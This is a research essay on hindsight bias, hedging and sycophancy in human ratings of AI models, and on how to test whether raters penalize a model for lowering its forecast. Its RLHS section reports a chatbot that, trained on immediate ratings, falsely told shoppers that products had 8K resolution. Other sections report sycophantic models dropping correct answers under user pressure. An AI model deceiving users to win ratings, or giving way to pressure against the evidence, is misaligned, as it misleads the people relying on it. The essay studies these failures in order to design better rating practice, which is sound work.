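*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the 1975 paper that started research on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read a final sentence reporting that one of the four outcomes had happened. Students who read only the account gave a British victory a 34% chance, compared with 57% for those who read that the British had won. All 24 such reports, most of them false, made the reported outcome seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

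Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. The average shift was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome.

Suppose learning of the approval raises a rater's estimates of the bridge's chances by 10.8 points throughout. The rater will think the chance was about 81% at the start and about 51% after the hearing was postponed. The assistant's original 70% and revised 40% will then look too low by the same amount, so the shift gives the rater no more reason to fault the revision than the original estimate.

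Knowing the outcome may also change how strong the evidence looks to a rater. Fischhoff asked students how relevant each fact in the account was. Those who read that the British had won rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, a rater who knows that the council approved the bridge may decide that the postponed hearing never meant much. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule then seems close to 1, and any revision looks like a mistake. If the council had rejected the bridge, the postponement would seem like an obvious warning, and the same rater might complain that lowering the estimate to 40% didn't go far enough.

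People who know the outcome can also misremember their own earlier estimates. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had students estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events that they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. For events that they believed hadn't happened, only 57% tended to remember lower ones. This asymmetry works against downward revisions, because the outcome contradicts them when the event happens. The upward shift appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and in 84% after three to six months. A user can check the transcript for what the assistant said in October, but it doesn't record what the user thought of the bridge's chances then.

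Courts also have to judge forecasters after the event. Bernstein et al. (*Looking Backward and Forward*, 2016) describe an Italian court that sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in jail for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. They argue that the court probably overestimated what the group could have known, because it knew the earthquake had happened. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists.

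### How solid the effect is and when it reverses

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database lists one success and two failures under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found an average *d* of 0.60 with 890 participants. The same team found a *d* of 0.40 among 608 people when they repeated a second classic experiment, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled *d* of only 0.12. The bridge calculation above may therefore overstate the shift in a typical rater.

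Hindsight bias also depends on how people explain the outcome and what they have at stake. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, separate it into three parts: misremembering one's own forecast, thinking the outcome was bound to happen, and thinking one saw it coming. Earlier research they review found that outcomes seem more inevitable when people have a meaningful explanation for them. In one variation on Fischhoff's experiment, the bias did not appear when readers learned that an unexpected downpour had changed the course of the battle.

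The bias can reverse. In another study that Groß and Bayen cite, people who lost money on a risky stock in a fictitious investment rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before. They may have been protecting themselves from blame. But disappointments that people couldn't have prevented sometimes come to seem more inevitable. *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias* suggests that reversals may also happen because people treat their surprise as a sign that the outcome was far from what they had predicted.

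If these findings apply to AI models, users and paid raters could react differently to the same conversation. A user who sold a house near the river because of the assistant's 40% estimate has a motive, which a paid rater lacks, to say that nobody could have foreseen the approval. Saying so would also excuse the assistant.

### Warnings and other remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to remove it. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, told 90 participants about the bias before they began. Some pages stated the outcome, and participants were supposed to answer as if they didn't know it. They gave the actual outcome an average probability of 59% on those pages, compared with 50% on pages that didn't state it.

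But the same people could still give an unbiased answer. When they saw the scenario again without the outcome and were asked not to use what they had just read, their average estimate fell back to 49%. Salmen and colleagues suggest that people treat a prominently displayed outcome as something the experimenter wants them to use, regardless of the instructions. Two weeks later, participants' answers followed the last answer they had given, whether or not it was biased.

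The study was small, and it measured probabilities instead of ratings of quality. Still, it suggests an easy precaution, removing the outcome from the rating page even when raters may already know it. Showing the outcome with a warning beside it would probably be less effective. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. The equivalent for a forecast would be to have raters write down what the new evidence was, and which way it pointed, before they score the revision.

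### How raters learn the outcome

Raters may know the outcome because they are rating an old transcript or giving user feedback late, and they may also find it on the web. A contractor who searches for the postponed hearing to check the assistant's facts will probably find the vote too. Banning searches would prevent this, but it would also keep contractors from catching false claims, so it is better to limit searches to pages published before the conversation. The developer can't hide the vote from ordinary users, but the date of their feedback shows whether they could have known the result.

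In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI model's. Some participants learned the real result after each couple. On average, they moved further towards the model's predictions, which makes sense because the model was usually right. But their revisions were also more erratic. They went beyond the model's number in 21% of cases, compared with 8% among participants who saw no results, and moved away from it in 7%, compared with 3%. When participants had followed the model but their own first guess would have been more accurate, they trusted it less on later couples.

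So people learn from a series of outcomes, but they also overreact to single ones. A user who asks an assistant about one bridge has only one outcome to judge by.

### The case for showing outcomes

Hiding outcomes from raters also has a drawback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings go wrong because raters don't know what happens next. The value of advice often depends on what happens when the user acts on it. A rater who hasn't seen the consequences has to predict them, and that prediction depends partly on what the assistant said. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for making people too optimistic.

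Their formal argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *s* be the state of the world after the conversation, *z* the user's state of mind, and *U*(*s*, *z*) the benefit the user can expect. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

In the first expression, *s* comes from the user's beliefs *b*, which the assistant can influence. In the second, it comes from *P*, a separate model of the world that doesn't take the conversation as input. The assistant can still affect what the user does, but it can no longer raise its rating by giving the user false hopes. This holds even if *P* is inaccurate, because the assistant can't make *P*'s errors more favorable to itself.

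Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. During training, a larger language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings. When it rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to shoppers became negative. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the rater learned before rating whether the purchase met the shopper's requirement, the chatbot trained on those ratings truthfully said that none of the products had 8K resolution.

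They then ran an experiment with 200 people, each of whom used one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product. Benefit scores ranged from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (of 5) | Rating after outcome (of 5) | Average benefit | Regret rate |
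|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings given after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the misleading chatbot slightly higher than the truthful one. A developer who hid every outcome from raters would either be unable to tell the two apart or choose the misleading one. The chatbot trained on later ratings also did better on separate tests of hallucination, sycophancy and privacy. These results are a strong argument against hiding every outcome from raters.

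### Why the bridge is different

The claim about 8K resolution was false when the chatbot made it, and the chatbot had the product details. A rater who learns that the screen isn't 8K has caught the chatbot in a falsehood. The council's approval doesn't show that the bridge assistant's estimate of 40% was wrong, because events with a 40% chance happen four times in ten.

Such errors average out over thousands of conversations under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, but not under preference votes, because a vote records which reply did better, not by how much. Suppose that raters always prefer the reply whose probability was closer to what happened, and that they compare replies on many questions where the true chance is 40%. The lower number wins whenever the event fails to happen, which is 60% of the time. So 40% beats 70%, as it should, but 10% beats 40% by the same margin,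 and 0% beats 10%. Yet the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for a forecast of 40%, 0.33 for 10% and 0.40 for 0%. Training on these votes would push the assistant towards 0%.

If the true chance is 80%, however, a correct revision from 95% to 80% usually loses the vote to staying at 95%. Raters who know the outcome and vote like this would reward overconfidence and penalize lowering a very confident estimate to a merely confident one, but they wouldn't penalize every downward revision.

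Hindsight simulation might avoid this by showing raters many simulated outcomes instead of one. If 40 of 100 simulated councils approve the bridge, an estimate of 40% looks right and one of 10% looks wrong. This fits the formula above, which averages over possible states of the world. But the shopping experiments didn't test stated probabilities, and raters would in effect be grading how closely the assistant agrees with the simulator.

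### When to hide the outcome

Raters should see a later fact if it shows whether something the assistant said was true at the time, and if the assistant knew that fact or could have looked it up. They shouldn't see the outcome of an event that was still uncertain when the assistant gave its estimate. In the bridge conversation, raters should be able to check whether the committee postponed its hearing and whether postponed projects usually fail, as the assistant said, but they shouldn't see the council's vote. The developer can separately use a scoring rule to compare the 40% estimate with the vote, together with many other forecasts and their outcomes.

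The condition about what the assistant could have known is needed for cases such as a private deal. Suppose a majority of council members had secretly agreed in October to approve the bridge, before the assistant revised its estimate. The matter was already settled, but neither the assistant nor the user could have found out. Showing raters the deal would mislead them as much as showing them the vote. If the council had announced the deal on its website, though, the assistant should have found it, and raters should be told about the announcement.

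Many replies mix factual claims with probabilities. Raters can first judge the reasoning and the revision on a page that doesn't show the outcome of the vote, then check the factual claims on a second page. Storing the two ratings separately keeps a low rating for a factual error from being mistaken for a dislike of revision.

### Correcting ratings that already reflect the outcome

A statistical correction may help with ratings that people have already given with the outcome in mind. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues developed one for course evaluations and peer review in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020). Students who get better grades tend to rate their courses higher, and authors tend to be happier with reviews when their papers are accepted. The university knows the grades, so it knows which students are likely to be biased upwards, but not by how much.

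The method treats each rating as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij}=x_i+b_{ij}+z_{ij}$$

Here *y* is the rating that person *j* gives to item *i*, *x* is the item's true quality, *b* is the bias caused by the outcome and *z* is random noise. For AI models, the items could be two versions of an assistant, and the outcome would be whether events vindicated or contradicted the forecast. The method finds the values of *x* and *b* that minimize

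$$\sum_{i,j}\left(y_{ij}-x_i-b_{ij}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}b_{ij}^2$$

on the condition that *b* is never higher after a worse outcome than after a better one. The number λ sets how reluctant the method is to blame bias. At zero it explains as much as it can by bias, and when λ is infinitely large it ignores bias and returns ordinary averages. To choose λ, Wang and colleagues fit the model to about half of the ratings, use it to predict the other half, and keep the value that predicts best. In their simulations the method beat plain averages when the bias was large and fell unevenly on the items. It usually did somewhat worse when the ratings contained only noise.

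The correction can fail completely when there are only two outcomes. Suppose raters give both versions of an assistant 4 after a vindicated forecast and 3 after a contradicted one, and that events vindicated 90% of the first version's rated forecasts but only 10% of the second's. The plain averages are 3.9 and 3.1, although raters treated the versions identically. The method leaves those averages unchanged whatever the value of λ. Relative to each version's average, every rating of a vindicated forecast is already higher than every rating of a contradicted one, so the condition on *b* has no effect. The method works only if the bias varies from rater to rater, as it did in the simulations.

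In that example, it is simpler to compare the two versions separately for each outcome. Both score 4 when the forecast was vindicated and 3 when it was contradicted, so the difference between them disappears. Wang and colleagues also tested a reweighted average for grouped outcomes, which did about as well as their main method in simulations with two groups.

Both corrections can also remove a real difference. If the first version was right more often because it forecasts better, comparing only replies with the same outcome hides that advantage, so the developer has to measure accuracy separately. Wang and colleagues' method also takes numerical ratings and would need adapting for preference votes between pairs of replies. They advise users to confirm the direction of the bias independently and to compare the corrected results with plain averages. If the two differ, they recommend getting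 more information before drawing a conclusion.

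## What existing preference data show about expressed doubt

Most preference data need no correction for outcomes, because the raters didn't know the outcomes. If these data show a dislike of doubt, the raters disliked how an answer sounded at the time. Researchers have looked for this dislike since 2023, but almost always in single answers, so their findings apply only indirectly to the bridge assistant.

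### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues investigated why chatbots rarely admitted doubt. They compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after training on human feedback. The earlier versions used more weakeners (phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's") than strengtheners ("I'm 100% certain it's"), but after the training, strengtheners were more common. This suggests that the feedback may have caused the change.

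Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets for phrases expressing certainty (strengtheners) and doubt (weakeners). Two came from OpenAI, one of answers to questions and one of summaries. The third was Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which contains conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the fourth was a synthetic set of paired replies. Both kinds of phrase were slightly more common in the rejected texts, although the researchers had expected raters to favour strengtheners. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

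A more recent count, reported in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), found the opposite in VLFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V, an AI model, rated replies about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies hedged more.

| Data | Wording | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with this wording was the preferred one |
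|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four text datasets | Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |
| Four text datasets | Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| VLFeedback | Hedge | 60.6% | 55.5% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. All three figures are close to 50%, which would mean no preference either way. The VLFeedback result may also have little to do with doubt. The most common hedge there was "suggests", which often introduces an inference in a description of a picture, such as "the wet pavement suggests recent rain". GPT-4V may have rated replies higher because they offered more inferences.

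The 47% may partly reflect worse answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their confidence on exam questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with weakeners. If hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters may have rejected some of them for their errors rather than their hedging.

The reward model that other developers had built from these datasets was far more one-sided than the raters' own choices. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording predicts that a rater would pick the plain reply more than 99 times in 100. The openings contained no answer, so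 the test may exaggerate the effect on complete replies. However, later tests of reward models on full answers also found a penalty for admitted doubt.

### Using a hedge and liking it

People can find a hedge useful without liking it. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game with an AI agent. For each of 106 questions, players saw the first words of the agent's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the agent about 10% of the time when those words expressed doubt, and about 90% of the time when they expressed certainty or began a plain statement, so players evidently took plain statements as confident.

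In a second version, players scored points and learned after each round whether Marvin had been right. When Marvin hedged only on wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw Marvin make five confident errors in the first 20 rounds. In later rounds they made the right decision only 86% of the time, even though Marvin's wording had become reliable. A third group instead saw Marvin hedge on five correct answers in the first 20 rounds, and afterwards recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 players, but the contrast is large. If the same is true of forecasts, an assistant that sticks to 70% against the evidence may lose trust that is hard to win back, while one that is needlessly cautious may lose it only temporarily.

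Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how an answer's tone affects people's beliefs. In their preregistered experiment, 304 people rated their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, read an AI's response that was hedged, emphatic or plain, and then rated their belief again. Plain responses moved people an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, emphatic ones 13.2 and hedged ones 10.6. The reward model had ranked the three styles in the same order.

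A smaller movement after a hedge is partly desirable, since a speaker who admits doubt is asking for less trust. But hedging also led some people to move away from the AI's position, which happened in 22.7% of trials with a hedged response, compared with about 17.5% of trials with either of the other two. In half of the tasks the AI was always right, so hedging on those tasks could leave people further from the truth than they started.

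None of this shows that users would rate the hedged answer lower. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which expressing a suitable degree of uncertainty raised trust and satisfaction compared with expressing too much confidence. Participants could apparently tell a sensible amount of doubt from too little.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Raters might also reward confidence because it hides mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving models hidden instructions about tone. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain reply, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the replies' quality, marked errors and judged assertiveness. The researchers then checked 300 replies themselves for each type of error.

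Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive replies. They also thought the cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though they contained fewer. Across all replies, assertiveness and quality ratings correlated at 0.68, and the cautious replies got the lowest ratings.

The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out when they compared error rates, but a reply can be useless without being a refusal. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it knew little about it and explained ordinary gin instead. Raters would have been right to mark that reply down. The correlation therefore probably overstates how much raters disliked doubt itself. Hosking and colleagues also point out that good replies may simply strike people as more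 assertive.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* approached the question from the other end, by asking which features of a reply best predicted raters' choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness. They then fitted this model:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}}$$

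Here φ is 1 if reply A shows more of feature *i*, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if both show it equally. α is the weight that raters seem to put on the feature. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences had the largest weight in predicting which reply raters preferred, followed by being authoritative. GPT-4's instructions defined authoritative replies as confident, commanding or forceful ones that "may not adequately express nuance". When Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis without some features, authoritativeness sometimes came first. Neither weight was large. If two replies differed in only one of these features, raters would prefer the one with that feature at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

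Both studies are old. Hosking and colleagues used models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2, and hh-rlhf dates from 2022. Today's models are much better and hedge differently, and raters have had years to get used to them.

### What predicts people's choices now

HUMAINE, Prolific's large comparison of AI models, is more current. Participants chat with two anonymous models about whatever matters to them and then say which was better. As of June 2026, the comparison covers 51 models and 23,707 people in the UK and the US.

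Prolific tried to predict the winner from each conversation, using features that included length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and automated quality scores. Its predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and nothing it tried raised that by more than about a percentage point. Prediction was easy when one reply was clearly better. Prolific suggests that choices between close replies may have depended on things its features couldn't capture, such as whether the answer committed to a recommendation or hedged.

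Prolific's own test doesn't support commitment to a recommendation as a general explanation of close choices, though such an effect would matter a great deal for revisions. Prolific used a language model to propose features that might explain past choices, and commitment was one of them. The model then scored conversations on these features without being shown which side had won, and adding the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. Commitment may still matter in some conversations.

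Prolific also estimated how much each feature helps a reply win when two equally strong models are compared. A reply with a typical advantage (one standard deviation) in achieving the user's goal wins about 56 times in 100, and one with the same advantage in sycophancy wins about 53 times. The better-calibrated reply wins about 48 times. So people still lean towards flattery and unearned confidence, as the older studies found, but they care more about whether the answer helped.

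Prolific warns that training on such ratings could make every developer's models slightly more flattering without leaderboards showing it, because leaderboards only rank models against each other. If models became less and less likely to revise their answers, that would be just as hard to see on a leaderboard.

### When the user wants the assistant to give way

The evidence so far points weakly towards a penalty for expressed doubt, though studies of sycophancy suggest that users may sometimes prefer an assistant that backs down. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of the same model. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason.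 Two others had instructions to agree with the user, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline version had no such instructions.

Naveed and Fain tested how well each version resisted a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. Separately, they collected ratings from the people in the discussions.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction, and below baseline for trust |
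| Baseline | 59.6% | No significant difference from the two agreeable versions |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | No significant difference from baseline |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | No significant difference from baseline |

On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the objective version and 4.26 for the baseline. The objective version changed its answers least but did worst, which is not what one would expect if raters mainly punished assistants for changing their answers. But users were judging how it handled their opinions, and they may never have seen it keep or change an answer under pressure. Naveed and Fain also note that the objective version may have differed in warmth as well as in agreement, so users may have objected to its manner.

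Still, the result suggests that ratings of a revision will depend on whether the user wanted it. Someone who says "I don't think so. Are you sure?" may be pleased when the assistant drops from 70% to 40%. Someone who hopes for the bridge and has pasted in bad news about it may be disappointed by the same drop. Only the second revision is based on evidence, so a developer who trained on both sets of ratings could teach an assistant to lower its confidence when users merely object, but not when they provide bad news. An average over all downward revisions might show no penalty.

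### Labels that change on a second look

Individual ratings also may not reflect settled opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model replies. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

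They judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference. In 14 others, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. In one of these, an annotator scored the same neutral answer 87 once and 54 another time. The question was whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could have seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. Raters could read a hedged forecast in the same two ways.

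These cases were selected because they were unstable, so they don't show how common instability is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. One objection to their argument is that random answers average out in a large dataset, but they still make a real dislike look smaller. If a third of raters in the four text datasets had chosen by tossing a coin, for example, a 47% overall win rate for hedged texts would mean a win rate of about 45.5% among the other raters.

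But inconsistent raters can differ systematically from consistent ones. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher out of 100. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Nobody has checked whether inconsistent raters also judge expressed doubt more harshly or more leniently. Prolific also doesn't know how much of the 34% of choices it failed to predict is noise, because it hasn't yet asked people to judge the same pair twice.

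If people build preferences from whatever stands out, the design of the rating page affects their ratings. A changed number stands out when the original is a few lines above it, but it might go unnoticed if the original is several screens up or the page shows only the final reply. Two developers with different rating pages could therefore measure different revision penalties from similar raters.

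Expectations may matter too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Changes in people's impressions of the model were predicted by whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it, but not by the quality of the finished work. People reported their impressions, met expectations and confidence themselves, so part of the link may be that a pleased person gives higher ratings on everything.

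An assistant's first estimate also creates an expectation. A user who reads 70% may start to count on the bridge, and a later drop to 40% would then disappoint them in a way that an initial 40% would not have. That would be a true revision penalty, because it depends on the earlier number. However, Morabito and colleagues varied what people read about a model before using it, and no one has tested whether a model's own earlier answer has the same effect.

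### Several reasons to dislike the same reply

When the bridge assistant writes "I was too optimistic earlier, and I now think approval is less likely, perhaps 40%", a rater could object that the reply hedges, is inconsistent with what the assistant said before, or admits an error. The studies of preference data measure only the response to hedging, and they don't separate its effect from that of wrong or unhelpful answers. Admitting an error might help the assistant, as it helped Sen and Lee's chatbot, while inconsistency might hurt it. None of the 23 features that Sharma and colleagues used measures whether a reply departs from what the assistant said earlier.

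Raters could therefore appear to dislike revision when they don't. Suppose that a user hopes for the bridge, and that raters compare a reply that stays at 70% with one that goes down to 40%. The second is less authoritative and fits the user's hopes less well. At the largest weights that Sharma and colleagues report, each disadvantage takes about 0.24 from the sum in their formula, and

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.48}}\approx 0.38$$

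Only 38% of raters would choose the lower estimate, even if none of them minded the change itself. For a user who opposes the bridge, the two effects cancel and the vote is even. If people mostly ask about things they hope will happen, a dataset of their conversations would seem to contain a large revision penalty for that reason alone.

Asking raters for separate scores on consistency, tone and accuracy is unlikely to solve this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply written for a different request. The crowdworkers called it irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself, though neither depends on the request. In HUMAINE, a single overall impression accounts for 65% of the variation across people's five ratings. A rater who dislikes the lower estimate for any reason may well call it inconsistent too.

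## How to test whether raters penalize downward revisions

A developer can try two ways to separate a dislike of revision from raters' other reasons for disliking a reply. The first is an audit of existing preference data, which finds revisions and adjusts for other differences between replies. The second is an experiment in which people judge conversations written to differ only in the earlier estimate. The audit costs little, but public data probably contain few usable revisions. The experiment can give a clearer answer, though only about conversations that researchers wrote. Both procedures below are proposals based on published methods.

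### Finding revisions in existing data

Automated tools can already identify what raters like, but they would miss revisions. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a network to break the difference between two replies into a few recognizable features, then measured how each feature affected raters' choices. In the hh-rlhf dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a reply's win rate by 14 percentage points, with length held equal. Their method uses only the two replies, but "I'd say 40%" is a revision only if the assistant gave a different number earlier, so an audit has to code the whole conversation.

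A language model could do most of this coding. It would first mark each turn in which the assistant restates a probability or confidence level, and record the old and new values. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people attach quite different numbers to the same probability phrase, so a move from "likely" to "unlikely" has a clear direction but no clear size. The audit should therefore record sizes only for numerical estimates. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting uncertainty phrases.

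The coder would then record the reason for the change. *Not One Belief* recommends separating what the user does from what new content the user supplies. A user can object without adding content ("I don't think so"), add content without objecting (the news item about the postponed hearing), or do both ("You're wrong, they've postponed the hearing").

Finally, the coder would look up whether and when the event happened. The outcome can't have influenced votes cast before then. If it predicts those votes anyway, the most likely explanation is that better forecasts came with better arguments, which would mean that the audit hasn't fully controlled for quality.

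People should check a sample of the AI's coding, because AI graders often disagree on subtle judgments. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) had three models grade the same pairs of replies for how far each agreed with the user. The models' kappa scores for which reply agreed more ranged from 0.29 to 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement is higher for simpler categories. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tuned its prompt on 100 examples and got a kappa of 0.81 between a model and human coders on what kind of help a user wanted. Random coding errors usually make a real penalty look smaller.

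### The audit regression

It is convenient to measure revisions in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 70% is 0.85 in log-odds and 40% is −0.41, so the bridge assistant's revision has a size of about 1.25. For each reply, let *h* be the assistant's earlier estimate in log-odds and *s* the estimate in the reply. The size of a downward revision, *d*, is *h* − *s* when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The size of an upward revision, *u*, is *s* − *h* when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If Δ means "reply A minus reply B", the regression is

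$$\ln\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)}=\alpha+\Delta\theta+(\beta+\beta_N N+\beta_O O)\,\Delta d+\upsilon\,\Delta u+\varphi\,\Delta s+\gamma_c\,\Delta c+\gamma_\ell\,\Delta \ell+\gamma_t\,\Delta t$$

Here θ is the general strength of the model that wrote the reply, *c* is correctness, ℓ is length and *t* is tone. *N* is 1 if the user supplied new information and 0 otherwise, and *O* is 1 if the user objected and 0 otherwise. α accounts for any tendency to pick the reply on the left.

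The sum β + β<sub>N</sub> is the effect of lowering an estimate after new information, and a negative value suggests a revision penalty. The sum β + β<sub>O</sub> is the effect of lowering it after a bare objection, where a negative value may be a reasonable response to an assistant that gave in. Pushback has no separate term because both models receive the same user message, so pushback can only change the effect of a revision.

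The equation combines two published models. Movva and colleagues regressed raters' choices on one feature at a time, controlling for length, and Miroyan and colleagues added differences between replies to a Bradley-Terry model. Both groups warn that such results are correlations. Like Sharma and colleagues' regression, the equation can adjust only for measured features.

Two of the controls, correctness and tone, need adjusting for forecasts. Correctness should record whether the reply's factual claims are true, because the voter couldn't know whether the event would happen. For tone, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides lists of hedges such as "perhaps" and boosters such as "clearly", with a rule for skipping negated ones. But its hedges include "likely" and "probably", which in a forecast may be the estimate itself. The coder should leave out the sentence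 that states the estimate before counting hedges and boosters.

As with the Bradley-Terry formula, replies to the same conversation can't separate a dislike of revision from a dislike of the lower number. By definition, *d* − *u* = *h* − *s*, so a shared *h* cancels, and

$$\Delta s=\Delta u-\Delta d$$

The regression therefore needs comparisons in which the two assistants gave different estimates earlier.

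### Which public datasets could work

The best public source of data is probably Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users question two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users can exchange several messages with both models before voting, and each model builds on its own earlier replies. One model may therefore start at 70% confidence and the other at 40%, with both ending at 40%. Arena's 2025 release contains 135,634 votes and was still the latest public release in September 2026, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026).

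| Dataset | Size | Earlier turns behind the two replies | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2025 release | 135,634 votes | Separate if the user sent several messages before the first vote | Main source |
| Search Arena | 12,652 votes | Separate in multi-turn conversations | Small, but its models can look up new evidence |
| hh-rlhf | 169,352 records | Shared | Can't separate a revision from a lower number |
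| WildFeedback | 20,281 pairs | Shared | Shows users' complaints, not their choices |

The hh-rlhf count comes from *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*. In that paper, Suh and Chang (2026) describe how crowdworkers continued each conversation from the reply they had chosen. WildFeedback's preferred replies, by contrast, come from a model that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had instructed to follow the user's apparent wishes. However, they also identified messages in real ChatGPT conversations where users expressed dissatisfaction, and an audit could check whether users complain more often after a revision.

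Arena users can also continue a conversation after voting, but these later votes are less useful for this test. According to LMArena (2025), the company behind the site, two new models then answer, usually with the winning reply as their shared history. The user has seen the previous models' names and knows that different models are now answering. If the earlier reply gave 70% and a new model gives 40%, no model has lowered its confidence. The user may also already agree with the 70% reply, having chosen it.

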